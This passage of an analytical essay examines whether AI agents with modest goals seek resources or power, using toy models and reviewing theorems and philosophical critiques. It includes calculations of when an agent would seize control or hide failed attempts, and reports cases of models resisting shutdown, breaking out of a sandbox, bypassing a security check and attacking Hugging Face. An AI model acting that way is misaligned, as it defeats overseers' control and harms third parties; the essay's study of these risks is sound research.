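Using more resources is worthwhile as long as the rate at which they add success probability, *k*e^(−*kr*), exceeds *c*. The agent stops when the two are equal, at *r* = ln(*k*/*c*)/*k*. If *k* is no greater than *c*, the agent uses no resources.

With *k* = 1 and *c* = 0.01, the agent uses 4.6 units and stops when it is 99% sure of success. If the cost falls to 0.000001, it uses 13.8 units, so a cost 10,000 times lower only triples the amount used. The amount still grows without limit as the cost approaches zero, and at exactly zero, as in the broom's case, there is no stopping point.

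Greater efficiency has the opposite effect. With the cost at 0.01, raising *k* from 1 to 10 cuts the agent's use from 4.6 units to 0.69. Greater capability can therefore raise or lower use, depending on whether the agent gets units at lower cost or gets more out of each one. However, greater efficiency doesn't reduce use on tasks that the agent can barely do. At the same cost, an agent with *k* below 0.01 uses no units, and as *k* rises past that point, use climbs to a peak of about 37 units at *k* = 0.027 before falling.

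The exponential formula is also kind to the optimist. It fits a series of independent checks, each of which catches the same share of the remaining faults. If doubt shrinks more slowly, so that the chance of failure is 1/(1 + *kr*), the agent stops at *r* = 1/√(*kc*) − 1/*k*, and the numbers look different:

| Efficiency *k* | Cost per unit *c* | Units used if doubt shrinks exponentially | Units used if doubt shrinks slowly |
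| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 999 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 1.6 | 316 |
| Any | 0 | No limit | No limit |

If doubt shrinks slowly with effort, an eightfold fall in cost is enough to cancel a tenfold gain in efficiency, but if it shrinks exponentially, the cost would have to fall by a factor of 10¹⁷. So whether a more capable system uses more or fewer resources on a modest goal depends on how quickly further effort reduces the remaining doubt, which probably varies a lot between tasks.

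Whether an agent keeps using resources also depends on what reason it has to save them. An agent with a single goal has no reason to save money or electricity for their own sake. Other goals can give it one, as they do for people, but only while some of them are unmet. *Paperclips* gives the example of an AI that wants an Armani suit, a Prada bag and a Rolex watch. Once it seems to have all three, it has no other use for its resources, and any of the items could be a fake. The only remaining reason not to keep checking is the risk that checking poses to the items themselves.

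The genie test suggested that people may also want little because getting more is hard. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, adds that many people who seem lazy grab lots of resources in board games. That is weak evidence, since most players know the game ends in an hour and hurts nobody.

### Keeping the car red

The argument from defence rests on doubt about the future rather than the present. The agent wants a state of affairs to last indefinitely. It can't rule out every future threat, more resources would reduce the danger, and it has no other use for those resources. Yudkowsky and Soares extend this to distant aliens who might arrive millions of years from now and encroach on the AI's space.

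Small risks add up over long periods. If the chance that somebody repaints the car is one in a million each year, the car has a 99.99% chance of staying red for a century, but only a 37% chance of staying red for a million years and less than 0.005% for ten million. At any constant yearly risk above zero, the chance that it stays red for ever is zero, so an agent that wants it red for ever has to keep reducing the risk. The broom had only a tenth of a percentage point left to gain, but this agent could lose nearly everything it cares about. For a permanent goal, defence is a much better reason to keep gathering resources than uncertainty is.

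But few tasks require a result that lasts for ever. The car's owner presumably wants it red until she sells it. Valuing the near future more than the distant future would also help. If the agent values each year 5% less than the year before, a yearly risk of one in a million reduces the total value it expects by only about one part in 50,000, and an alien fleet a million years away doesn't matter. Grace notes that people usually discount the future heavily and rarely have goals a hundred years ahead, so developers may have little commercial reason to train AI systems to have such goals. She adds that training for short-term goals might still produce long-term ones, though it isn't clear that it would.

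Defences can also backfire. A ring of armed robots around a parked car draws far more attention than the car's paint does. The most likely threats to the paint are people, and the agent might either reach an agreement with them or fight them. Which of these better serves a modest goal is a separate question.

### One preference that nothing satisfies

Yudkowsky and Soares's third argument is that if even one of an agent's preferences can never be fully satisfied, its preferences as a whole can't be either. People, for example, can get enough air but still want more wealth. Once the agent had satisfied its other preferences, it would prefer to use all the remaining resources of the universe on the one it could never fully satisfy.

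In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) consider systems that can do science on the scale of curing cancer, which is already an ambitious task. They expect training to produce goals with many components, some ambitious and some not. For the whole goal to be bounded, every component would have to stop motivating the system once it had reached some bounded outcome. They argue that developers don't have fine enough control to keep every component in the narrow range where it is safely bounded but still lets the system do hard tasks.

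An insatiable preference needn't have any visible effect, though. Suppose an agent has met all its other wants and gains a further 0.001 × ln(1 + *r*) in utility from *r* extra units of resources, but loses *c* in utility for each unit it acquires. It will take 0.001/*c* − 1 units, or none if *c* is above 0.001. With the same preferences, it takes nothing and looks content when *c* is 0.01, but takes 999 units when *c* is 0.000001. Watching a system while resources are still hard for it to acquire may therefore not reveal such a preference.

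The agent's other preferences may also weigh against taking the resources. Suppose taking them would mean hurting people, and the agent counts this as a loss of 1. To make up for it, the logarithmic preference would need about e^1000 units, a number with more than 400 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. A preference worth 0.001 per unit, with no logarithm, would need only 1,000 units. Both preferences are insatiable, but only the second is likely to outweigh the agent's objection to hurting people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the term "rapid swamping" for agents that value some goal so strongly that a feasible amount of it would outweigh the disvalue of disempowering humanity. He thinks those who predict catastrophe have to show that developers would build such an agent. He notes that a system that placed slightly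 too much value on people's drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't be a disaster.

All this protection depends on the agent having a preference that weighs against taking resources. If none of its preferences concerns what people lose, an agent with even a weak logarithmic preference for resources will take everything it can get without sacrificing anything else it values.

The argument also assumes that an agent adds its preferences together. An agent might instead judge an outcome by whichever of its preferences is least satisfied. Its satiable preferences would then cap the outcome's value, and once they were fully met, more of the insatiable one would add nothing. Training might produce either arrangement, or something with no clear formula. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely entirely on the sum. *If Anyone Builds It* describes it as one of several "attempts at valid simplifications"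 of their deeper claim about which kinds of planning are simple and stable.

### Prices, stopping points and deadlines

If the trouble is that the goal doesn't penalise using more resources, a designer could add a penalty for effort. *Laziness in AI*, a post on LessWrong, proposes harsh penalties for hard work. At any time, half of the utility still available would depend on keeping work below some threshold for the next hour. A system that stayed below the threshold would permanently secure 50% of its utility after one hour, 75% after two, and 87.5% after three.

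But this penalty for working halves every hour. The post doesn't specify how much the task is worth, so suppose it is worth a tenth as much as all the hours of rest together. After four idle hours, the system would lose only 0.0625 of the total utility from resting if it worked flat out for ever, which is less than the task is worth. After a full day, it would lose only about 0.00000006, so it would gain by working flat out for ever even for a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of success. A constant penalty would avoid this, but a system given a very hard job might then never start.

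A penalty on resource use can also measure the wrong thing. One commenter suggested counting effort in joules, so that an AI that valued smiles would say friendly words to people instead of wiring up their faces. The harmful option happens to take more energy in that example, but an AI needs very little energy to send a message that tricks a thousand people into working for it, and those people supply most of the energy for the work. Russell describes the general problem in a passage that Soares quotes. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system can affect, the system will often push the rest to extreme values. The bottom row of the table therefore still applies to anything the designer leaves out of the penalty.

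A second reply is to let the agent stop when it is sure enough. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggested accepting a certainty of 89 to 95%. In the exponential version of the toy model, an agent that stops at 95% uses 3.0/*k* units. In this respect a stopping point is better than a price, because the agent doesn't use more resources when the price falls, and greater efficiency only reduces what it uses.

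Asking for at least a 95% chance of success still leaves gaps. The broom can still aim for 99.9999%. Penalising it for exceeding 95% would give it a reason to avoid looking into the cauldron, or to make a small hole, because a single look will usually make it almost certain that the cauldron is full. The target also has to apply to the agent's own estimate, since an agent that needs the real chance of success to be 95% can doubt whether it has reached that level and start checking. And being 95% sure of having cured a cancer may take enormous resources.

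*Lazy AI*, another proposal on LessWrong, would reward a system for finishing a task sufficiently well and then staying dormant until it gets a new instruction. If waking up reduces its reward, dormancy is something to defend, like the red paint, and the system has a reason to make sure beforehand that nobody wakes it.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagined an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. He argued that it has no reason to hoard resources or invent new technology, because that would only delay the milk. *Paperclips* replies that the AI would deliver the milk first, and might then turn the Earth into computers to confirm that it had. According to the post, a goal with a deadline, such as delivering the milk within ten minutes, should be less of a problem, because the AI will have either succeeded or failed by then.

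The conclusion seems right, but the deadline removes only the AI's ability to act on its doubt, not the doubt itself. At minute eleven, the AI may be just as unsure about the milk as Gallow's AI is. Gallow's AI can always fetch another quart, so it has a use for the result of a check. For the AI with the deadline, nothing can improve the outcome once the ten minutes are over, so a check has no value.

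A deadline doesn't restrain the AI during the first ten minutes, when a capable system might close every road in the city to get the milk through. It also depends on the clock. If the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that its clock is fast, and there is no penalty for using resources, it still has a reason to carry on after the deadline. Even a tiny penalty would remove that reason, so deadlines and penalties work better together than either does alone.

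*Paperclips* also defends goals that repeat, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year. Turning the planet into checking equipment might cause a geological disaster or provoke human resistance, and either could spoil next year's production. *Paperclips* argues that after thousands of recounts, those dangers are more likely than a miscount. But they restrain the AI only while they last, and according to the post, resistance has its best chance early on. A yearly target with no final year also gives the AI a reason to defend its factory indefinitely.

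### Using more and doing harm

An agent that uses more than its task requires may be wasteful without being dangerous. Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: power and resources may be useful for many goals, agents may pursue them, and agents may pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

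The arguments from uncertainty and defence support the claim that resources are useful. They also support the claim that the agent will pursue resources, if it gives up almost nothing to get them. They support the claim about catastrophe only if the amounts are large compared with what people need, or if the agent does harm in getting them. For example, going from 4.6 units to 13.8 is harmless if a unit is a kilowatt-hour, but alarming if it is a continent's electricity supply.

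In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between goals that can be fully satisfied and goals that can be easily satisfied. An AI that would be content with a single galaxy has a goal that can be fully satisfied, but that doesn't protect the people who live in that galaxy. Even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems' worth of resources would start on Earth, and the most straightforward way for it to reach the rest might be to extract Earth's resources until nobody could live here. It could meet its goal in full without killing anyone, but if it didn't care about people, it might not bother to spare them. An AI that could meet its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant would be much less worrying, provided that uncertainty or defence didn't increase its demand for resources.

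A system can also do terrible harm while using very few resources. Thorstad quotes Russell's story of a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to test millions of possible drugs. The goal is finite, and the system might stop as soon as it had the cure. More computing power might even have prevented the disaster, if it had let the system test the drugs faster on simulated tissue than on people.

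## Whether a modest goal gives reason to seize power

Russell's cancer-curing system harms people as a means to its goal, but it does not aim to rule them. Whether an agent with a modest goal would also take control from people depends partly on what it expects to get if it leaves them in control.

### Cooperating for 100 units

Suppose an AI system needs 100 units of some resource and has no use for more. If it cooperates with people, it has a 95% chance of getting the 100 units. It could instead try to seize everything people own, which would bring it a billion units. If the attempt fails, people shut the system down and it gets nothing.

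Success by either route would fully meet the goal, so the agent only has to compare their chances of success. It cooperates when an attempt to seize control has a 60% chance of succeeding, but makes the attempt if growing capability raises that chance to 97%.

An agent whose utility is linear in resources, meaning that every unit is worth as much as the last, has far more to gain. It expects 95 units from cooperating, so it prefers to gamble on a billion units once its chance of winning exceeds 95 in a billion, or about one in ten million. The other agents from the paperclip gamble fall in between:

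| Agent's utility from *n* units | Chance of success above which it tries to seize control |
| --- | --- |
| *n*, up to a cap of 100 | 95% |
| *n*/(*n* + 1) | 94% |
| √*n* | 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300 |
| *n* | About 1 in 10 million |

The agent in the second row always wants more, but it behaves almost like the capped agent because 100 units already give it 99% of the utility it could ever have. This choice depends more on utility having a low upper bound than on whether the agent can be satiated.

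The cap also limits how much the agent can gain by seizing control. Even if it were certain to win, its chance of meeting its goal would rise by only five percentage points. If it also had a slight dislike of overthrowing people, worth 0.06 on a scale where meeting its goal is worth 1, it would cooperate however capable it became. The linear agent's dislike would have to be worth almost a billion units to have the same effect. But a capped agent with no such dislike will overthrow everyone for an extra two percentage points, because it gives no weight to the harm to people.

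The agent's choice also depends heavily on whether anyone would notice a failed attempt. If nobody notices, the agent can go back to cooperating and still has its 95% chance. An attempt that nobody could ever notice carries no risk, so the agent would make it however small the chance of success. With a 60% chance of success, it would try if people noticed fewer than about 8% of failures. A more capable system may be better at both winning and hiding its failures, so it could try to seize power well before its chance of winning reaches 95%.

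Capability should also make cooperation more reliable, though perhaps not by much. Part of the missing 5% is the risk that people break their word, run short of the resource or switch the system off, and a system can't remove all of that risk by doing better work. Developers could reduce it, for example by paying systems that cooperate.

Seizing control of everything is also rarely the easiest way to get 100 units dishonestly. If the agent could steal them with a 98% chance of success, it would prefer theft to both other options. It would then have no reason to go further, unless it expected people to take the units back.

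### Counting goals in Pac-Man

The probabilities in this example are arbitrary, and different ones would give a different answer. Several researchers have tried to show more generally that an agent is better off with more power for most of the goals it might have.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain their version with a choice from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose his utility function gives the three outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

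| Death | Cherry | Apple | Does a maximiser survive? | Chance that a satisficer with threshold 3 survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | No | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | No | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Yes | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Yes | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Yes | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Yes | 1 |

A maximiser chooses death in two of the six possible orders of preference over death, the cherry and the apple, and survives in the other four. This ratio doesn't depend on the particular utility values. For any utility function that ranks death highest, swapping the values of death and the cherry produces one that ranks the cherry highest, and swapping the values of death and the apple produces one that ranks the apple highest. So for every utility function that favours death, there are two that favour staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli count staying alive as seeking power because Pac-Man has a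 choice of outcomes only while he is alive.

An earlier paper by Turner and others had already proved a result of this kind for agents that behave optimally. The new theorem covers any decision rule that is "retargetable". Let A be a set of outcomes, such as death, and let B be another, such as the two fruits. A rule is *n*-retargetable from A to B if it meets two conditions:

1. For every goal that makes the agent more likely to choose A than B, there are *n* ways of rearranging the values that each make it more likely to choose B than A.
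2. Different rearrangements never produce the same new goal, even if they start from different goals.

Therefore, among all the rearrangements of any goal, at least *n* times as many favour B as favour A. This is because, as in the Pac-Man argument, each goal that favours A has *n* partners that favour B, and no two goals share a partner. If going right led to 500 times as many outcomes as going left, at least 500 times as many utility functions would make a maximiser go right. An agent that walks into the ghost whatever its goal isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

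### Agents that do not maximise

The last column of the table matters more for modest goals because it covers a satisficer, which picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. In two of the six orders, death is worth 0, so only the two fruits qualify and the satisficer is certain to survive. In the other four, death and one fruit both qualify, and it survives half the time. Turner and Tadepalli state in their caption that two-thirds of the orders favour survival for every rule they tabulate, but their entries for the satisficer favour survival in only a third of the orders and show a tie in the rest. No order makes the satisficer more likely to die than to live, so the theorem still holds.

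The same result provably holds for several other decision rules: picking the worst option, picking at random with better options more likely, picking the best of a few randomly drawn options, and picking at random from the top fraction of options, as a simple quantiliser does. More generally, it holds for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, provided that the larger set of options contains *n* copies of the smaller one and that swapping in those copies leaves the full set of options unchanged. But this quantiliser treats all options as equally likely to begin with, so the result would not cover one that drew its options from a trusted source, such as records of what people do.

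This shows that satisficing doesn't by itself remove the tendency, and that the tendency has little to do with ambition. Averaged over the six orders, the maximiser and the satisficer both survive two times in three, and so does an agent that ignores its goal and picks one of the three outcomes at random. The six orders give each value to each outcome equally often, so any rule that depends only on the values picks each outcome a third of the time on average. Two of the three outcomes require survival, so the average survival rate is two in three however strongly the agent optimises.

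A satiable goal produces many ties, as the satisficer's threshold does. Suppose that giving up power leads to a single outcome and keeping it leaves a choice of 99 others. Each outcome either meets the goal or doesn't. If every arrangement is equally likely, a maximiser's preference depends on how many outcomes meet the goal:

| Outcomes out of 100 that meet the goal | Keeping power is better | No difference | Giving up power is better |
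| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 90 | 10% | 90% | 0% |

A goal that most outcomes would meet usually gives no reason to keep power. But a goal can take very little to achieve and still be met by only a few outcomes. For example, it takes little to put one cup of coffee on a particular desk, but most possible outcomes don't include that cup.

### Agents that cannot leave the first room

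Turner and Tadepalli also apply the theorem to rising capability, using the Atari adventure game Montezuma's Revenge as an example. Suppose a reward depends only on the screen the player sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most such rewards favour leaving.

But an agent can't respond to a reward that it never finds. Turner and Tadepalli discuss this problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does. DQN, an algorithm published in 2015, explored too poorly to learn to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could make it leave. An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms might stay in the first room when a key is worth more than a sword, and leave when the sword is worth more. They expect Go-Explore, an algorithm built to explore well, to be even more retargetable.

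They suspect that the same is true outside games. On this view, the trained agents of 2022 didn't resist shutdown because they couldn't work out how, even if their goals gave them reason to. If so, an incentive to seize power could exist for years without visible effect, and good behaviour by weak systems would be poor evidence of how strong ones would behave. Experiments on more recent systems are a better guide to whether this is right than the theorem.

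Turner and Tadepalli add that their results don't prove that anyone will build a power-seeking AI. An AI might share human interests, or its decisions might not be retargetable. They also warn that a system trained on some reward won't necessarily pursue that reward afterwards, and the theorem counts goals without showing which ones training will produce.

### Stripping regions that the agent does not value

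A separate model describes what an agent does to parts of the world it has no interest in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions. The agent can act in each region, and its actions can use up or produce resources. Its total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility.

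Some actions pay for themselves. Solar panels, for example, take energy to make but eventually return more than they took. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like this a "cheap lunch", and prove three theorems about an agent that finds one in some region:

1. If the agent is indifferent to the region and can spare the resources that the plan needs, at least one of its best overall strategies takes resources from there.
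2. If those resources would also let it achieve strictly more elsewhere, all of its best strategies take them.
3. The second result still holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as it cares less than it stands to gain elsewhere.

They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X, or it can spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it may value them more in some regions than in others. If it places no value on one region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere for it to change, it burns every bit in that region except perhaps one. If it values the region, it turns some bits into 1s and burns the rest, again leaving at most a single 0. In either case, people who lived there and liked their pattern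 of 0s and 1s would lose it.

However, the agent in this example always wants another 1. Suppose it wanted only ten 1s outside the region it doesn't value, and six were already there. It would have to burn four bits to get the other four. After that, more energy couldn't improve anything, so the second theorem would no longer apply. The first still would, so burning everything else in the region would be exactly as good as leaving it alone. The agent would then leave the rest alone if burning bits had even a slight downside, but burn it all if there were even a slight doubt about whether the ten 1s were secure.

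Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who expect a superintelligence to leave humans alone because there is plenty of energy in space. An agent that wants as much energy as possible will take what is in space and what is on Earth, unless collecting Earth's would take more resources than it yields. They doubt it would, since each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day. Their reply is good if the agent's demand has no limit, but an agent that needed only ten kilowatt-hours a day could get them from about four square metres, if it captured all the light.

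The agent in the model can also trade with people, and it does so as long as trading brings in more than taking does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is reasonable to expect, but only while the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. The 100-unit agent switches for the same reason, although it compares chances of success rather than amounts.

The agent in the paper's model always finds the best strategy, which no real system could do. The paper acknowledges that the model can't be used to predict when a more limited system would begin to strip regions, and that it doesn't deal well with several powerful agents competing for the same resources.

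### Biases and guarantees

Gallow, the philosopher behind the milk-delivery example, accepts the idea of a randomly chosen goal but reaches a much less alarming result. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he asks what an ideally rational agent would probably do if we knew nothing about its desires. He finds that, given any two complete plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. He also finds three biases, towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's desires, and choices that lead to more choices later.

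The third bias sounds like power-seeking, but it can also make an agent reckless. Suppose an agent with random desires can take a prize today and end the game, or wait and choose from nine other prizes on later days. Today's prize has only a one in ten chance of being the best, so the agent will probably wait. Gallow's draft of the paper describes another agent with random desires, which can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin with a round of Russian roulette, so the agent will probably play, despite a one in six chance of dying.

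He adds that an agent can be more likely to do one thing than another and still be unlikely to do either. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either. Even if random desires made an agent somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, both might be very unlikely.

A commenter on the draft objected that most agents with random desires would gain by improving their technology early and using the extra control later. Gallow replied that such a case involves two opposing biases. More of the available plans begin by gaining power, but those plans also tend to leave more to chance, and he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

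The commenter answered that comparing pairs of complete plans hides the effect that people worry about. If an agent has ten plans and nine of them begin with improving its technology, each plan may be as likely to be better than any other as to be worse, but there is still a nine in ten chance that the best plan begins with improving technology.

The same answer includes a case in which neither of Gallow's two biases applies. The agent faces no uncertainty and always has the same number of options. A long list of numbers describes the world, and at each step the agent can change a number by 0.01. If it uses one step to improve its technology, each later step changes a number by 0.1. With a million steps available, an agent with detailed preferences about the whole list would want the upgrade.

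This seems right to me for ambitious goals, but an agent with a modest goal might not need better technology. If its goal is only to raise one number by 5, it can do so in 500 small steps, well within the million it has. Better technology would cut that to 51 steps, which helps only if finishing sooner matters.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that what matters is whether power helps with the goals future systems will actually have, which will reflect human intentions, training data and technical limits. Conclusions drawn from random goals may therefore be unreliable, whether they are alarming or reassuring. This applies especially to modest goals, since a developer who limits a goal on purpose is trying to produce an unusual one.

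Philosophers also disagree about individual items on Bostrom's list. Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible of them. But in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent could let people change its goal without being irrational, and it would have one fewer reason to take control from them.

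### Useful power and pursued power

Bostrom's argument relies on the idea that power promotes many different goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that this requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. One kind of account defines promotion by whether an action makes success more probable, and another by how well the action fits the goal. Sharadin argues that neither supports a dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

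The 100-unit agent shows why the meaning of "promote" matters. Taking a 60% chance of seizing control makes the agent much more likely to succeed than doing nothing would, but less likely than cooperating would. A defender of Bostrom could drop the word "promote" and compare expected utilities, which gives a definite answer. But that answer depends on what else the agent could do, so the usefulness of power alone doesn't determine it.

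Thorstad applies his distinction between useful power and pursued power to the theorems. He argues that the theorem for optimal agents, which Turner and Tadepalli later extended, doesn't show that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. That theorem is mostly about avoiding shutdown. An agent might avoid shutdown to benefit humanity or save the whales, and it could do so without disempowering anyone.

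He also uses the counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either we can remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that its states are all much alike, in which case counting states is not a good way to predict what the agent would do.

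A defender would probably accept the second option and count only differences likely to matter for a trained system's goals. Developers train systems to affect the world, so outcomes in the world would count for more than different ways of counting sheep. This reply is sensible, but it relies on a claim about what training produces, not on a theorem about nearly all goals.

Thorstad's last objection is that even if most rearrangements of an agent's values would make it behave badly, it doesn't follow that the agent could easily have turned out that way. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would have her rob an old lady instead of helping her across the street, but her upbringing didn't pick her values at random. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would train different goals into a system, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change her priorities.

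A developer who aims for a modest goal, such as one capped at 100 units, has more reason to fear that the system will learn the same goal without the cap than that it will learn a random rearrangement of it. Without the cap, the system would seize control at a chance of success of about one in ten million, rather than 95%. Neither the theorem nor Thorstad's objection shows how often training would produce this error.

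Grace's doubts concern the agent more than its goal. She accepts that a strict utility maximiser would soon seek control of anything that gave it leverage, but the looser kinds of goal-directedness that make a system useful needn't make it so zealous. Turner and Tadepalli's results for other decision rules only partly address these doubts. They show that a satisficer tends to end up among the larger set of outcomes, but not that it would try hard to get there, and in most of the Pac-Man orders it is just as likely to walk into the ghost.

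### Agents close to absolute power

Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to state what is true in the idea without assuming regions or a particular kind of reward. His agent maximises expected utility as it moves through a tree of choices and chance events. Each path through the tree ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. He draws the agent's utility function at random, favouring no outcome over another and ruling out no possible goal. He then defines power in several ways and finds that it is a convergent goal under each definition, though more strongly under some than others.

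Tarsney also proves that none of these definitions can rank every pair of options. Suppose one option lets the agent choose between outcomes A and B, and another lets it choose between C and D. Without knowing the agent's goal, we can't say which option gives it more power or which it will take. He concludes that instrumental convergence may often be of little use for predicting behaviour, but that it is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

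A simple calculation suggests that even a modest goal can give an agent reason to seize power. If an agent values its best possible outcome at 1 and its worst at 0, a 97% chance of absolute power is worth at least 0.97 to it, whatever its goal, because absolute power would let it bring about the outcome it likes best. It would therefore prefer that chance to any alternative worth less than 0.97. Many agents would seize control on this basis, including the 100-unit agent, which values cooperation at 0.95.

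A modest goal can still keep an agent from seizing power. If cooperation were 99% reliable, the same agent would keep cooperating even when a seizure had a 97% chance of success, while an agent that wanted as many units as possible would seize power at much lower odds. The calculation also assumes that control puts every outcome within reach. That assumption fails for an agent that cares how it gained its power, because no amount of control can undo the seizure.

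## How current AI systems behave on limited tasks

Turner and Tadepalli suspected that the AI systems of 2022 accepted shutdown only because they couldn't work out how to avoid it. Systems have since become much more capable, so researchers can begin to test this. The evidence comes from experiments and accidents in which language models had a small job, such as solving a few maths problems or retrieving one piece of data, and some went much further than the job required.

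Nobody can yet determine a model's goals from its internal workings with much confidence. Investigators rely instead on the model's behaviour and its chain of thought, the text that many recent models generate as they work through a task. Claims about what a model wanted or believed are therefore inferences, and the chain of thought may omit some of what drives the model's choices.

### Maths problems with a shutdown in the middle

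In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether thirteen leading models would let a script shut them down. Thorstad describes the experiment in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Each model had to fetch and solve maths problems one at a time. Partway through, the model received a message warning that its next request would start the shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems.

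The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. This looks like the coffee robot's reasoning on a small scale, since a model can't finish its problems once it is off. Thorstad isn't surprised, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and the models had no reason to think shutdown would do anything but interrupt it.

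Schlatter and colleagues then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over literally everything else. All three are among the most capable of the thirteen models, so capability is a poor explanation for the spread between 0% and 72%.

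Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that even the stronger instructions were ambiguous. When they told three leading models that complying meant continuing to request the next problem, the models stopped resisting shutdown. The models also stopped resisting when told that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, and that they would be wiped out.

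That second result is hard to explain if the model values its own survival, because it should then have resisted more when given the news. The result fits a model that tries to follow its instructions as it understands them, and that at first took "finish the problems" to be the more important one. Allowing shutdown becomes part of such a model's task once the instruction to allow it is clear, whereas the coffee robot's goal includes only the coffee.

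Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but says this is little evidence of what future systems would do when a catastrophe was at stake. He notes that the experiment involved no significant harm, that it was one study of one task, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model out of thirteen. These objections are fair, although an operator in a hurry may not phrase a shutdown request as carefully as DeepMind's team did.

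### An hour's work to post one result

Ambiguous instructions also played a part in an incident at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the internal use of a model the company had designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

One of the model's jobs came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on the public site GitHub. Its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, blocked the upload, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the result.

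Posting one result is a very modest task, but nobody had limited how much effort the model could put into it or what it could do when something got in its way. According to OpenAI, earlier models would stop at such a barrier and return to the user.

In a second case, a user asked the model to solve a problem. The model noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions and tried to obtain them. When a security check stopped it, it found a way around the check. It was open with the user about what it was doing, both in its comments and in its reasoning.

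OpenAI gives two explanations. The first is persistence, which helps the model with hard problems but also gives it more chances to find a way past an obstacle. The second is forgetting, which can lead a model to break a restriction without any unusual motive. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour within bounds for longer.

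The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole run instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged the missed cases to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the next several weeks.

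Turner and Tadepalli could point to the contrast between the new model and its predecessors, which may have had just as much reason to post the result but not found a way to do it. But OpenAI had also built the new model to keep trying, so ability and persistence changed together. A cleaner test would give the older models a way to post the result that they were capable of finding, and see whether they used it.

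### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident so far also began with a small assignment. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a target program and one known weakness in it, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The task is finished once the agent submits the flag. About 700 of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

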